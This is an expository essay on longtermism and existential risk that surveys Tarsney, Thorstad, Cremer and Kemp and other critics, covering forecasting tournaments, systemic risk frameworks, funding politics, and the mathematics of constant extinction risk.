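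Tarsney's figures weaken the point about compounding. In his expansion model, with one nullifying event every 100,000 years, research into survival is 33,000 times as good as the health programme, and 99% of that value arrives within about a million years. A longtermist can therefore accept Schwitzgebel's point about the billion-year future and still count much of this value.

The point about cluelessness is harder to answer, because a civilisation can last without staying good. Tarsney suggested that societies might drift between good and bad political systems or moral codes, so that the expected value of keeping civilisation going is close to zero. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if the good and bad possibilities balanced almost exactly. But a longtermist also needs the balance to be positive, and someone with a range of reasonable probabilities may find that some of them make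 it negative.

In *The Scope of Longtermism*, David Thorstad accepted that longtermism may hold for some decisions but argued that such decisions are rare. He thought that for most acts, either the chance of a large long-run effect falls faster than the size of the effect grows, or the possible good and bad effects roughly cancel. The search for dangerous asteroids is a plausible exception, because astronomers know what they are looking for and what an impact would do. A donor who can give to any cause may have a similar option, but a city council choosing between a library and a swimming pool probably doesn't. Thorstad's claim directly challenges expansive longtermism, the view that good ways to improve the far future are common, but leaves the minimal version mostly intact.

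### Why extinction is easier to predict

The best reply to all these doubts applies mainly to extinction. If humanity dies out, it will almost certainly still be absent in a million years, and nobody has to forecast elections, inventions or the birth of a dictator to know that. Tarsney thought it safe to assume that a replacement civilisation would arise no more than once in a million years. The only difficult predictions are about the danger itself, which may be a few decades away, and about whether a particular project would reduce it.

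Permanence removes one large source of uncertainty, but the lost future might not have been good, and a later catastrophe might have cut it short anyway.

This reply is weaker for broad strategies. Tarsney expected reforms of institutions and values to be less lasting than humanity's survival, because later generations can undo them or would have made the same improvements anyway. A reform with a 1% chance of being reversed each year has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. Some reforms may last much longer, but reformers would need to know in advance which ones, and on the sceptical view Tarsney describes, nobody understands societies well enough to predict this.

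A supporter of broad work can answer that a reform needn't last for a thousand years. If better diplomacy prevents a war that would have ended civilisation, the benefit will remain even if the diplomats' institutions disappear a century later. Broad strategies can therefore have lasting effects by helping civilisation survive, though they depend on a longer chain of causes. This answer doesn't apply to efforts to improve the values of a civilisation that will survive anyway.

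### The record of forecasters

Forecasting evidence gives some reason for modesty even about the next few decades. Tarsney cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' political and economic predictions became less accurate the further ahead they looked, and were only somewhat better than chance after about five years. A study of technology forecasts found that long-term ones did worse than random guesses. There is no comparable collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

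In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. From June to October they made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, and tried to persuade one another. Since nobody can pay a prize in 2100 for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers also rewarded good explanations and accurate guesses about what other participants would say. Karger and colleagues (2023) reported these median forecasts in *Forecasting Existential Risks*:

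| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The expert figures for AI come from AI specialists. Months of discussion did little to bring the experts' and superforecasters' estimates closer, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped careful argument would produce agreement. But even the superforecasters' 1% would justify a serious effort to prevent extinction if such an effort could work.

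In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. Overall, experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, but both had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had estimated a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had estimated 8.6%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' record in other fields is therefore a weak reason to prefer their estimates for AI. The result doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, since a forecaster who misjudges how fast AI will improve may still be right about how dangerous it will be. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how worried they were about the long term.

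### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Forecasters in the tournament knew what the questions were, but people can also be ignorant of the possibilities themselves, which philosophers call "unawareness". A scientist in 1900 could not have estimated the probability of nuclear winter, because the idea did not exist. Tarsney notes that most of the existential risks people now worry about were almost unimaginable a century ago, and he lists unawareness among the problems his model leaves out.

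People can also be unaware of their options. Tarsney imagines someone who knows the chances of every outcome and writes a book telling key people how to put civilisation on a good path. The book contains enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them. Any of us could physically type that book, but we don't know what to write. Thorstad argues from this limited awareness that excellent long-term options matter less than they seem to, since an option that nobody has thought of can't guide a decision.

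Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, drew a broader conclusion in *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025). He argued that when people describe the future only in rough categories, and know they have missed important possibilities, they should not assign precise expected values to their options. For someone who cares impartially about all consequences, it may then be indeterminate whether any project is better than another. He applied this to work to prevent extinction, because its side effects and the value of the future it protects are both uncertain.

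One possible answer is to assume, as Greaves did with the dictator, that unknown possibilities are as likely to favour one act as the other. That seems reasonable for the old lady at the roadside, but less convincing for a grant to an AI laboratory, where people already have specific reasons to expect both unforeseen benefits and unforeseen harm.

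## Critics of the field's methods, funding and politics, from 2018

In the 2010s several researchers began to study existential risk by asking which parts of civilisation would fail under many different dangers, which they could do without foreseeing every danger. Beard and Torres place this work in the field's third wave. Other critics were more worried about who paid for the research and what sort of future the field's founders wanted to protect.

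### Starting from what breaks

Environmental scientists use the term "planetary boundary" for a limit on how far people can safely disturb a natural system, such as the climate. In *Integrating the Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk Paradigms*, Baum and Handoh (2014) proposed a boundary for humanity as well, and asked whether crossing a planetary boundary would push humanity across it. Their example was phosphorus, which farmers spread as fertiliser and rain washes into rivers and seas. The runoff can ruin a lake for fish without threatening civilisation. If most environmental damage were like that, someone who cared only about human survival would have less reason to prevent it.

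Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) proposed a more general scheme in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*. They asked which critical system would fail in a catastrophe, how the failure would spread around the world, and why people would not prevent or limit it. They defined a critical system as anything, from sunlight to the electricity grid, whose disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form.

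An asteroid impact, a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could each cause the food supply to fail worldwide. Under the cause-by-cause method, an asteroid specialist recommends telescopes, a volcanologist studies eruptions, and an expert on nuclear war recommends disarmament. The next table applies Avin and colleagues' questions to these three disasters and to a computer worm.

| Trigger | What fails | How the failure spreads | What people could have done |
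|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Sunlight, then harvests | Dust in the atmosphere | Deflected the asteroid |
| Super-eruption | Sunlight, then harvests | Ash and fine particles in the atmosphere | Stored more food |
| Nuclear war | Sunlight, then harvests | Soot in the atmosphere | Disarmed |
| Computer worm | Electricity, then food deliveries | Digital networks | Kept manual backups |

Avin and colleagues point out that ways of producing food without sunlight would help after an asteroid, an eruption or a nuclear war, so they may deserve more attention than a specialist in any one threat would give them. Suppose, with invented figures, that this century has a 1% chance of a nuclear winter and a 0.2% chance of an equally deadly volcanic one. A food programme that halved the deaths in either would look six times as valuable to someone who counted both risks as to a volcanologist who counted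 only eruptions. The programme would do little about the worm, which leaves plenty of grain but prevents people from moving it.

The cause-by-cause method can also miss disasters that start small. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, note that even a moderate eruption could be catastrophic if it damaged infrastructure on which many other systems depend. They also imagine a war that stops governments from spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to mask global warming, after which the planet would heat up rapidly. A specialist who judged the spraying only by its direct effects might call it safe.

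But Avin and colleagues' scheme contains no probabilities or costs, and they accept that a precaution against several threats is not automatically the best use of money. The eight scenarios in their main table are mostly familiar single threats, such as an asteroid impact or a pandemic. None is a famine with several ordinary causes, such as a poor harvest, a trade dispute and a closed port. They also left human failures out of their tables because the number of combinations would grow too large. For example, an outbreak that began because nobody monitored livestock would need a different entry from one that escaped from a laboratory. Yet these failures can matter as much as the hazard. Before the Fukushima accident, for instance, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it.

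Disaster researchers analyse such failures in terms of hazard, exposure, vulnerability, capacity and response, as *A gentle introduction to risk frameworks beyond forecasting*, Nathaniel Cooke's guide for effective altruists, explains. In a famine, the hazard might be an eruption. A city that imports its grain is exposed, and empty warehouses make it vulnerable. If frightened governments then ban grain exports, their response makes the famine worse. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* argues that much of the danger comes from hazards and vulnerabilities that the global system itself produces. Keeping almost no spare grain makes a trading network cheap to run in a normal year but causes it to fail in a bad one.

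In *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, Kuhlemann (2019) tried to explain why researchers neglect some dangers. She distinguished "sexy" risks, which are easy to describe neatly and usually involve technology, from "unsexy" ones, which build up gradually through ordinary behaviour and are hard to study or explain. Her main example was overpopulation, which she considered the most unsexy and pervasive of all global catastrophic risks. In a talk on the same subject, she said that unsexy risks may be more urgent than some or all of the sexy ones.

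Her distinction may explain why more philosophers write about superintelligence than about shrinking aquifers. It doesn't show which is more dangerous, because a problem that people ignore for bad reasons may still be small. Experts also disagree about whether the world has too many people or too few. Still, effective altruists who take neglectedness seriously should want to check whether an unsexy risk is also large and tractable.

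The two methods are compatible. Cremer and Kemp do not want researchers to stop studying particular hazards, and effective altruists had themselves proposed similar ideas, such as Ord's risk factors and the layered defences of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. Researchers still disagree about how much a chain of failures contributes to extinction. Hunger might kill billions and still leave survivors, whereas a hostile superintelligence might look for them. If so, spare food could save an enormous number of lives while reducing extinction risk only slightly.

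Cremer and Kemp reply that the story about superintelligence is itself speculative, and that a field looking for a single hazard able to kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They would rather ask how much a process such as climate change adds to the total chance of extinction. That is a better question, but the answer is also speculative, because nobody has a tested model of how climate change would lead to extinction.

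### The techno-utopian approach

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so *Democratising Risk* was a criticism of their own field. They gave the name "techno-utopian approach" to a set of beliefs drawn from transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism:

1. A future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value.
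2. Failing to achieve that future would be an existential catastrophe.
3. Humanity has an overwhelming duty to avoid such a catastrophe, even by exceptional means.

They did not claim that everyone in the field held all of these beliefs. As evidence of the approach's influence, they counted 1,046 citations of Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013, against 24 for a 2018 paper that offered an alternative framework. They admitted that the comparison was imperfect. Bostrom's 2002 paper had been out for 16 years longer.

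Cremer and Kemp had better evidence that few people share these beliefs. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they object to letting a small group with unusual values, financed largely by a few technology billionaires, judge which risks everyone else should run.

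Ord wanted humanity to reach safety before choosing its future in the long reflection. Cremer and Kemp doubt that this order is possible, because nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe without some idea of what that potential is. For example, a ban on further AI development would look like safety to one person and permanent stagnation to another.

They concede that this problem hardly arises for extinction, which almost everyone wants to avoid. So they propose studying the chance of extinction separately from the question of which future is best. A virologist can estimate how many people a virus would kill without deciding whether humanity should settle the galaxy. The separation works less well when governments have to act, because a measure that reduces the risk may also leave people less free or less wealthy.

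Cremer and Kemp were especially worried about such measures. They use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' tendency to seize emergency powers in response to threats and then keep them. Fear of nuclear war, for instance, led the United States to give one person the authority to launch its nuclear weapons. They cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where the executive had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster.

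Against this background they criticised Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might by default devastate civilisation. If individuals could easily make weapons of mass destruction, he suggested, only extreme policing might prevent disaster. He described a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that every citizen would have to wear. Bostrom published the hypothesis in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications, and promoted it to a wide audience, though it could be read as a thought experiment about an unlikely world.

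Cremer and Kemp complain that existential risk researchers too readily assume that bans on dangerous technologies will fail. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines, but a 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon seems to have stopped most further work. This suggests that governments can sometimes give up a military technology, though it is weaker evidence about AI, which could be far more profitable.

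They want to make the field more democratic by having a wider range of people do the research and ordinary citizens deliberate on its recommendations before governments adopt them. They cite work suggesting that diverse groups solve problems more accurately than groups of similar experts, and they think voters would be unlikely to accept a catastrophe that might kill them.

A longtermist can answer that the people with most to lose from extinction are not yet born and can't vote, and that a small research field doesn't have to mirror the whole population, since people with other values fill almost every other field. This is a good defence of a philosophy seminar but a poor one for researchers who advise governments, as some already did in 2021.

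### Did dependence on donors silence critics?

When the paper came out, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. They had shown drafts to more than 20 people, choosing about half because they expected them to disagree. By her account, many of these reviewers were generous and improved the argument, while others tried to prevent publication, mostly because they feared it would offend donors. Some senior researchers told the pair privately that anyone who criticised the movement's central figures might lose access to its money. Cremer said she did not know whether they were right.

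MacAskill said publicly within a few days that he was sorry about what had happened and offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who had heard many private conversations among its leaders and donors, thought the fears were unwarranted. Later critics reported that others had kept quiet to avoid losing grants.

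This personal testimony is evidence of fear, but it does not establish that any donor punished a critic. Fear can silence people even when donors are tolerant. The movement's online forum lists nearly 500 posts under criticism, which shows that many members speak up, but nobody can count the posts that people decided not to write. An anonymous survey comparing researchers who depend on the movement's grants with those who don't would be more informative than either side's anecdotes.

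An anthology that Beard co-edited reprinted the paper in 2024, and in that version Cremer and Kemp added that the dominant approach suits the interests of elites who help cause existential risk.

Cremer also proposed protection for whistleblowers, public lists of each organisation's funders, reports on conflicts of interest, and less reliance on the movement's donors within five years. She later said she had discussed her ideas with MacAskill but that his team did not pursue them. After FTX collapsed, *If EA community building could be net negative what follows* called it surprising that effective altruists were still discussing these proposals so little in public. Protecting whistleblowers would have been worthwhile even if every fear about donors was mistaken, because whistleblowers can also expose fraud.

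### What a calculation leaves out

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan had already criticised effective altruism on political grounds in 2015, in a review of MacAskill's first book. She asked how anyone could calculate the expected value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary. Doing so would require estimating the probability and value of a world unlike any that people have known. A method that ranks options by expected value will tend to favour what donors can already measure and to leave the existing distribution of power unchanged.

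Crary (2023) takes this further in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, arguing that effective altruists try to judge well-being from a god's-eye view and that this hides injustice from them. To understand why an Indigenous community is poor, for example, one has to know who took its land and which laws still keep it from recovering, and a count of malaria deaths doesn't include that history.

Some effective altruists answer that they can in principle evaluate a political movement. Crary thinks their impersonal method prevents them from doing it well. Her conclusion seems too strong, since a historian could explain the injustice and an economist could estimate what returning the land would achieve. But poor evidence is hardly a reason for effective altruists to refuse to guess at the effects of a land rights campaign, since they have guessed at the effects of AI safety research on evidence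 that is no better.

Crary's practical example is climate change. She objects that Ord and MacAskill ask whether warming could cause extinction when it is already killing and displacing people, many of them in communities with long histories of mistreatment. She adds that they consider clean energy and international agreements but no deeper change to the economy. A longtermist could accept that criticism and support more radical climate policies, because the argument about extinction doesn't depend on capitalism.

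Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, also doubts longtermism, for a different reason. He suggests that helping people out of poverty and into education is about as likely to improve humanity's prospects as anything else we could do. If the present is not a decisive moment in history, the help will still have been worthwhile. Crary rejects even this compromise because Singer would keep the impersonal method.

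### Utopian ends and ruthless means

Émile P. Torres, who has also written a short book against longtermism, argues that the promise of a near-perfect future could make any crime seem justified. If 10¹⁶ lives depend on avoiding extinction, killing a million people to reduce the risk by one in a billion appears to save ten times as many people as it kills. Cremer and Kemp compare the danger to Stalin's use of Marx, who never intended to justify a brutal dictatorship, and they do not accuse longtermists of planning such crimes.

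Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, replied to Torres's book. He conceded that many of the criticisms of Bostrom were fair, but argued that newer versions of longtermism avoid them:

| Torres's objection | Belfield's reply |
|---|---|
| Longtermism depends on total utilitarianism | Ord also appeals to duties to the past and to the virtues |
| It counts simulated people | Trillions of people could live on Earth without any |
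| It prizes absurdly small reductions in risk | Good policies, such as arms control, might cut existential risk by 1–10% |
| It requires people to become posthuman | After the long reflection, humanity could choose to stay as it is |
| It justifies mass surveillance | The main dangers come from states and companies, so watching individuals achieves little |
| It justifies mass murder | The same objection applies to every form of consequentialism, and longtermists favour peace and disarmament |

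Belfield is right that a person can want to prevent extinction without wanting to fill the galaxy with computers. But a duty to one's ancestors does not imply that effects on the far future matter more than everything else. Cremer and Kemp make this point about Ord's additional grounds, which support concern about extinction much better than they support strong longtermism. The older vision also persists in the last chapter of *The Precipice*, which dwells admiringly on space settlement and human enhancement.

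His reply about murder shows that longtermists share the problem with others, but the temptation is stronger when the future at stake is larger. Greaves and MacAskill offer more protection, because their argument about duty covers only options that violate nobody's rights, but a politician could use their arithmetic without that condition. The best practical safeguard may be to assume that anyone who concludes that a massacre would save humanity has made a mistake.

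Torres also attacked Beckstead's remark that saving a life in a rich country may do more for the far future than saving one in a poor country, arguing that such reasoning would reinforce racial privilege. Belfield answered that longtermists aim to benefit future generations, who have no political power, rather than today's rich. Longtermists, Belfield included, don't have to accept Beckstead's claim about productivity. Those who do can reply that saving lives costs more in rich countries, but that reply holds only as long as the cost remains higher.

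### Where the ideas came from

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres published a paper about a group of movements they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism (an early libertarian form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation that machines will soon surpass human intelligence), cosmism (a vision of humanity spreading through space and merging with technology), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the movements helped start the race to build AI that can do almost anything a person can.

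In *Effective Altruism*, a companion to her work on the movement's founders, Gleiberman (2023) makes a similar case and calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. In 2002 the transhumanist James Hughes advised his colleagues to emphasise safety and democratic values if they wanted public support. Gleiberman thinks Bostrom and others did something similar when they began to stress existential risk, while still hoping to create the technologies they warned about. They continued to recommend much of what they had before, including superintelligent AI and space settlement.

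The people and ideas do overlap, but the acronym can make the overlap look more complete than it is. Effective altruists include people who give to malaria charities and have never read Bostrom. Hughes's advice also fits a simpler explanation, that some transhumanists came to believe the technologies were dangerous.

Even a complete history would not show whether the arguments are sound. Suppose an astronomer who works for a rocket company announces that an asteroid will hit the Earth. Her employer would profit from a mission to deflect it, but other astronomers can check the orbit. If she said only that she had a strong feeling about an asteroid nobody else could see, her employer's financial interest would be a good reason to doubt her.

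A critic can check the arithmetic in *Astronomical Waste* without knowing anything about Bostrom's politics. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe depend much more on personal judgement, so it matters if the people who make them share the same friends, funders and hopes for the future. Their shared background is a reason to seek estimates from outsiders, but it does not show whether the true probability is higher or lower.

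### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics say warnings about extinction distract from harm that AI already does. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", but asks why people can't worry about both. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) repeats the critics' charge and lists lost jobs, bias and the concentration of computing power among the problems that need immediate action.

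Members of the public seem able to worry about existential risk and current harms at the same time. In experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge that warnings about existential risk distract people from current harms. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), people who read such warnings became more concerned about catastrophes, but no less concerned about current harms. This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry.

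Policy debates seem to have followed the same pattern, at least at first. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the distraction argument premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported. It cites a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that policymakers and the public were not ignoring current harms as discussion of existential risk increased, and that attention to those harms had grown in some cases. But a comparison over time can't rule out that attention might have grown faster without warnings about existential risk.

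Neither the experiments nor these trends measure what happens inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the experiments leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. A regulator with ten AI specialists can't assign all of them both to controlling superintelligence and to stopping biased software from rejecting job applicants, and a graduate can't spend the same 40 years studying both problems.

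Effective altruists cannot easily deny that work on AI draws resources from other causes, because their method of comparing causes assumes that money and labour are limited. Greaves and MacAskill want a donor to choose AI safety over bednets, and on their view this choice is justified even though some children will go without nets. Global health funding kept growing while the movement expanded its work on AI, so the loss is whatever the people and money devoted to AI would otherwise have achieved.

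## Whether continuing risk shrinks the value of survival, from 2022

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *High risk, low reward*, which he first shared in 2022, that believing humanity has a one in five chance of dying out this century can weaken the case for working to prevent it, even though such a high risk seems like an excellent reason to act. If the danger stays that high, humanity probably won't last long even if it survives this century, so there is less of a future to save.

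Thorstad challenges the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value. He accepts the total view and expected value theory for the sake of argument, and disputes only how much future his opponents should expect.

### A future with constant risk

Thorstad begins with a simple model, which the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Each century also carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − *r*)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − *r*)³, and so on, so the expected value of the future is:

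*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

With a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth 4*v*, or four centuries of human life. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*.

Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone.

1. If humanity survives this century, it gains the century's value and still has the rest of the future ahead: *v* + *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* = *v* ÷ *r*.
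2. The project reduces this century's risk from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, so it raises the chance of survival by *fr*.
3. The expected gain is *fr* × *v* ÷ *r* = *fv*.

Cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth the same whether *r* is high or low. If *r* is 20%, the cut adds two percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5*v*. If *r* is 2%, it adds only 0.2 points, but that future is worth 50*v*. The gain is 0.1*v* in both cases, and removing all of this century's risk would gain only *v*.

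The pessimist's case gets weaker if we compare cuts of the same absolute size, which might seem fairer because halving a 20% risk may be harder than halving a 2% one. Removing a tenth of a percentage point gains 0.005*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 0.2%.

Greaves and MacAskill estimated that $1 billion of AI safety work would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If a century contains ten billion lives and the total risk stays at 20% per century, that reduction is worth 5 × 10 billion ÷ 100,000, or 500,000 lives. The same money spent on bednets would save about 250,000. Constant risk therefore reduces AI safety's advantage over bednets from a factor of 4,000, on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of future lives, to a factor of two. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be valuable, but in his model a project that removes only a trillionth of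 this century's risk would be worth less than lifting several people out of poverty.

### Growth and lasting reductions

Later centuries may have more people, with longer and better lives. Thorstad therefore tried letting the value of a century grow in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed (linear growth), its square (quadratic) or its cube (cubic). Cubic growth matches Tarsney's model of space settlement. The gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* becomes *fv* ÷ *r* with linear growth and *fv*(2 − *r*) ÷ *r*² with quadratic growth. For a 10% cut, he gets:

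| Growth in value | 20% risk a century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | 5 million *v* |
| Cubic | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* | 75 billion *v* |

Growth can make reducing risk astronomically valuable, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. With quadratic growth, raising the estimate of risk from 0.2% to 20% makes the same proportional cut in risk about 11,000 times less valuable.

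If each century were at least 25% more valuable than the last, the expected value of the future would be infinite even at a constant 20% risk per century. Thorstad thinks nobody should expect such exponential growth to continue forever. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries. He adds that Elon Musk is more than a million times richer than he is but probably not a million times better off, so growth in wealth can overstate growth in value.

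Growth that eventually ends can still help the pessimist. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that a civilisation doomed to destroy itself after 10,000 years could first create enormous value, perhaps in the form of happy digital minds. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century and every century after the tenth is worth a million times as much as this one. A 10% cut in this century's risk would then gain about 10,700*v*. If the increase in value came only after the fiftieth century, the gain would fall to about 1.5*v*, because humanity would almost certainly have died out before then. So this reply to Thorstad works only for someone who expects a huge increase in value fairly soon. Thorstad makes a similar point about settling space.

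A project might also reduce the risk in later centuries, for instance by founding an institution that lasts. If it removes all risk for the next ten centuries, it gains ten times *v*. If it cuts the risk by a fraction *f* in every century forever, it gains:

*f* ÷ (1 − *f*) × *v* ÷ *r*

If the risk is 20%, permanently cutting it by a tenth, to 18%, raises the value of the future from 4*v* to about 4.56*v*, a gain of five-ninths of the value of a century. Even a permanent 90% cut would add only 45*v*, and no known policy could guarantee a cut that large.

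In all these models, extinction risk works like a discount rate. A 20% risk each century is equivalent to valuing each year about 0.22% less than the year before. This rate reflects only the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy the future, unlike the discount rates that most moral philosophers reject.

### Why the danger has to be temporary

People who think existential risk is high now can still expect an enormous future if they think the danger will pass. The "time of perils" hypothesis is that this risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. The phrase comes from Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilisations on many planets invent the means to destroy themselves and that only some learn to control these inventions in time to survive.

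Suppose that the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century after that. A project that cuts this century's risk by 10% has the following effects:

- The chance of surviving this century rises from 80% to 82%.
- The chance of surviving both dangerous centuries rises from 64% to 65.6%.
- A future with a risk of 0.01% a century is worth 0.9999*v* ÷ 0.0001 = 9,999*v*.
- The gain is 0.016 × 9,999*v*, or about 160*v*.

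The same project gained 0.1*v* when the risk stayed at 20% forever. But if the danger lasts for twenty centuries, humanity has to survive nineteen more after this one, and its chance of doing so is only 1.4%. The gain then drops to about 3*v*. Thorstad's results for other cases show that the danger has to be both short and followed by great safety:

| Risk a century after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
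|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

(His text gives 160*v* for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula gives 16*v*.)

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. For one, the danger lasts a weekend, after which she can expect a long and happy life, so she should spend heavily on staying alive. For the other, it lasts a year, so she will almost certainly die whatever she does and might as well enjoy the time she has.

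### Would the risk fall?

Pessimists usually blame the present danger on powerful new technologies. Later technologies will probably be more powerful, so pessimists need some reason to expect the risk to fall.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power. Ord suggested that humanity as a whole could acquire virtues such as unity and patience even if individuals changed little. Thorstad asked how this would happen and how much safer it would make people. A government that represented everyone would care about only twenty times as many people as the government of a country with 5% of the world's population, so he concluded that unity would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important as it already is to such a country. But in the example above, the risk has to fall by a factor of 2,000. Voters might also reject a government much more patient than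 they are.

His reply about unity compares how much a government cares about a risk with how far the risk will fall, but we can't infer the second from the first. If two nuclear powers merged, they might care only slightly more about human survival, yet the danger of a war between them could almost disappear. But he is right that neither Sagan nor Ord explained why the total risk should fall so far or so soon.

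Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, which are unlikely to devastate two planets at once. But Ord put all natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 a century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth, or escape infection by a group able to infect everyone on Earth. Colonies many light years apart would be safer, because they would have years to prepare for a disaster spreading from elsewhere, but he expects settling them to take many millennia. In *X-risk agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objects that nobody can be so confident about the limits of technology even a few centuries from now.

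Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an economic argument in 2020. In his model, society divides its workers and researchers between consumption and safety, and the risk at any time is:

δ × *C*^ε ÷ *H*^β

Here *C* is the output of consumer goods, *H* is the output of safety, and δ, ε and β are constants. If ε and β are equal, the risk stays the same when both outputs double and falls when only safety doubles. As people grow richer, an extra television adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. A society that allocated its resources well would therefore shift them towards safety. Under some conditions the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero, fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

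Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has three objections:

- Consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas pessimists mainly fear technologies such as AI and synthetic biology.
- Safety research can create dangers of its own. A device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it.
- The model assumes that society spends the right amount on safety. Each country would prefer others to pay, and pessimists themselves complain that governments spend far too little.

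A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum version of Thorstad's argument, suggests that the result depends mainly on safety research reducing risk exponentially and fast enough. That might be true of vaccines, but nobody has shown it for superintelligent AI.

Advanced AI might itself end the danger, for instance if a single system controlled civilisation and managed every other risk. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission, since many pessimists think AI is the greatest danger because they expect it to be so powerful. Chappell suggests that a well-designed AI could use surveillance to stop threats far more effectively than human police, though he wants liberal protections against abuse. Without those protections, Ord's "world in chains" might replace extinction as the main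 thing to fear.

AI may also be dangerous mostly while people are first developing it. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, separates such transition risks from continuing dangers like nuclear war, much as Beckstead had done. A model with a constant *r* treats both the same way. Even after a safe transition, Ord's estimates without AI leave a risk of about 7.4% a century. If that continued, the future would be worth only 12.5*v*, so the AI would also have to reduce the other risks for the future to be worth much more.

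### Three mistakes in earlier estimates

In a 2023 working paper, Thorstad looked for the same problem in published calculations, and found two others.

The first mistake is to confuse cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at any point over a long period, with the risk in each century. Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point at 100 million lives, on the assumption that humanity could last another billion years. But for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average risk must be below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20% risk per century that many pessimists accept. Nobody alive today controls the risks that people will take in ten thousand years. If the goal is an average of one in a million per generation and one generation runs a 10% risk, the next 100,000 generations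 would have to run no risk to make up for it.

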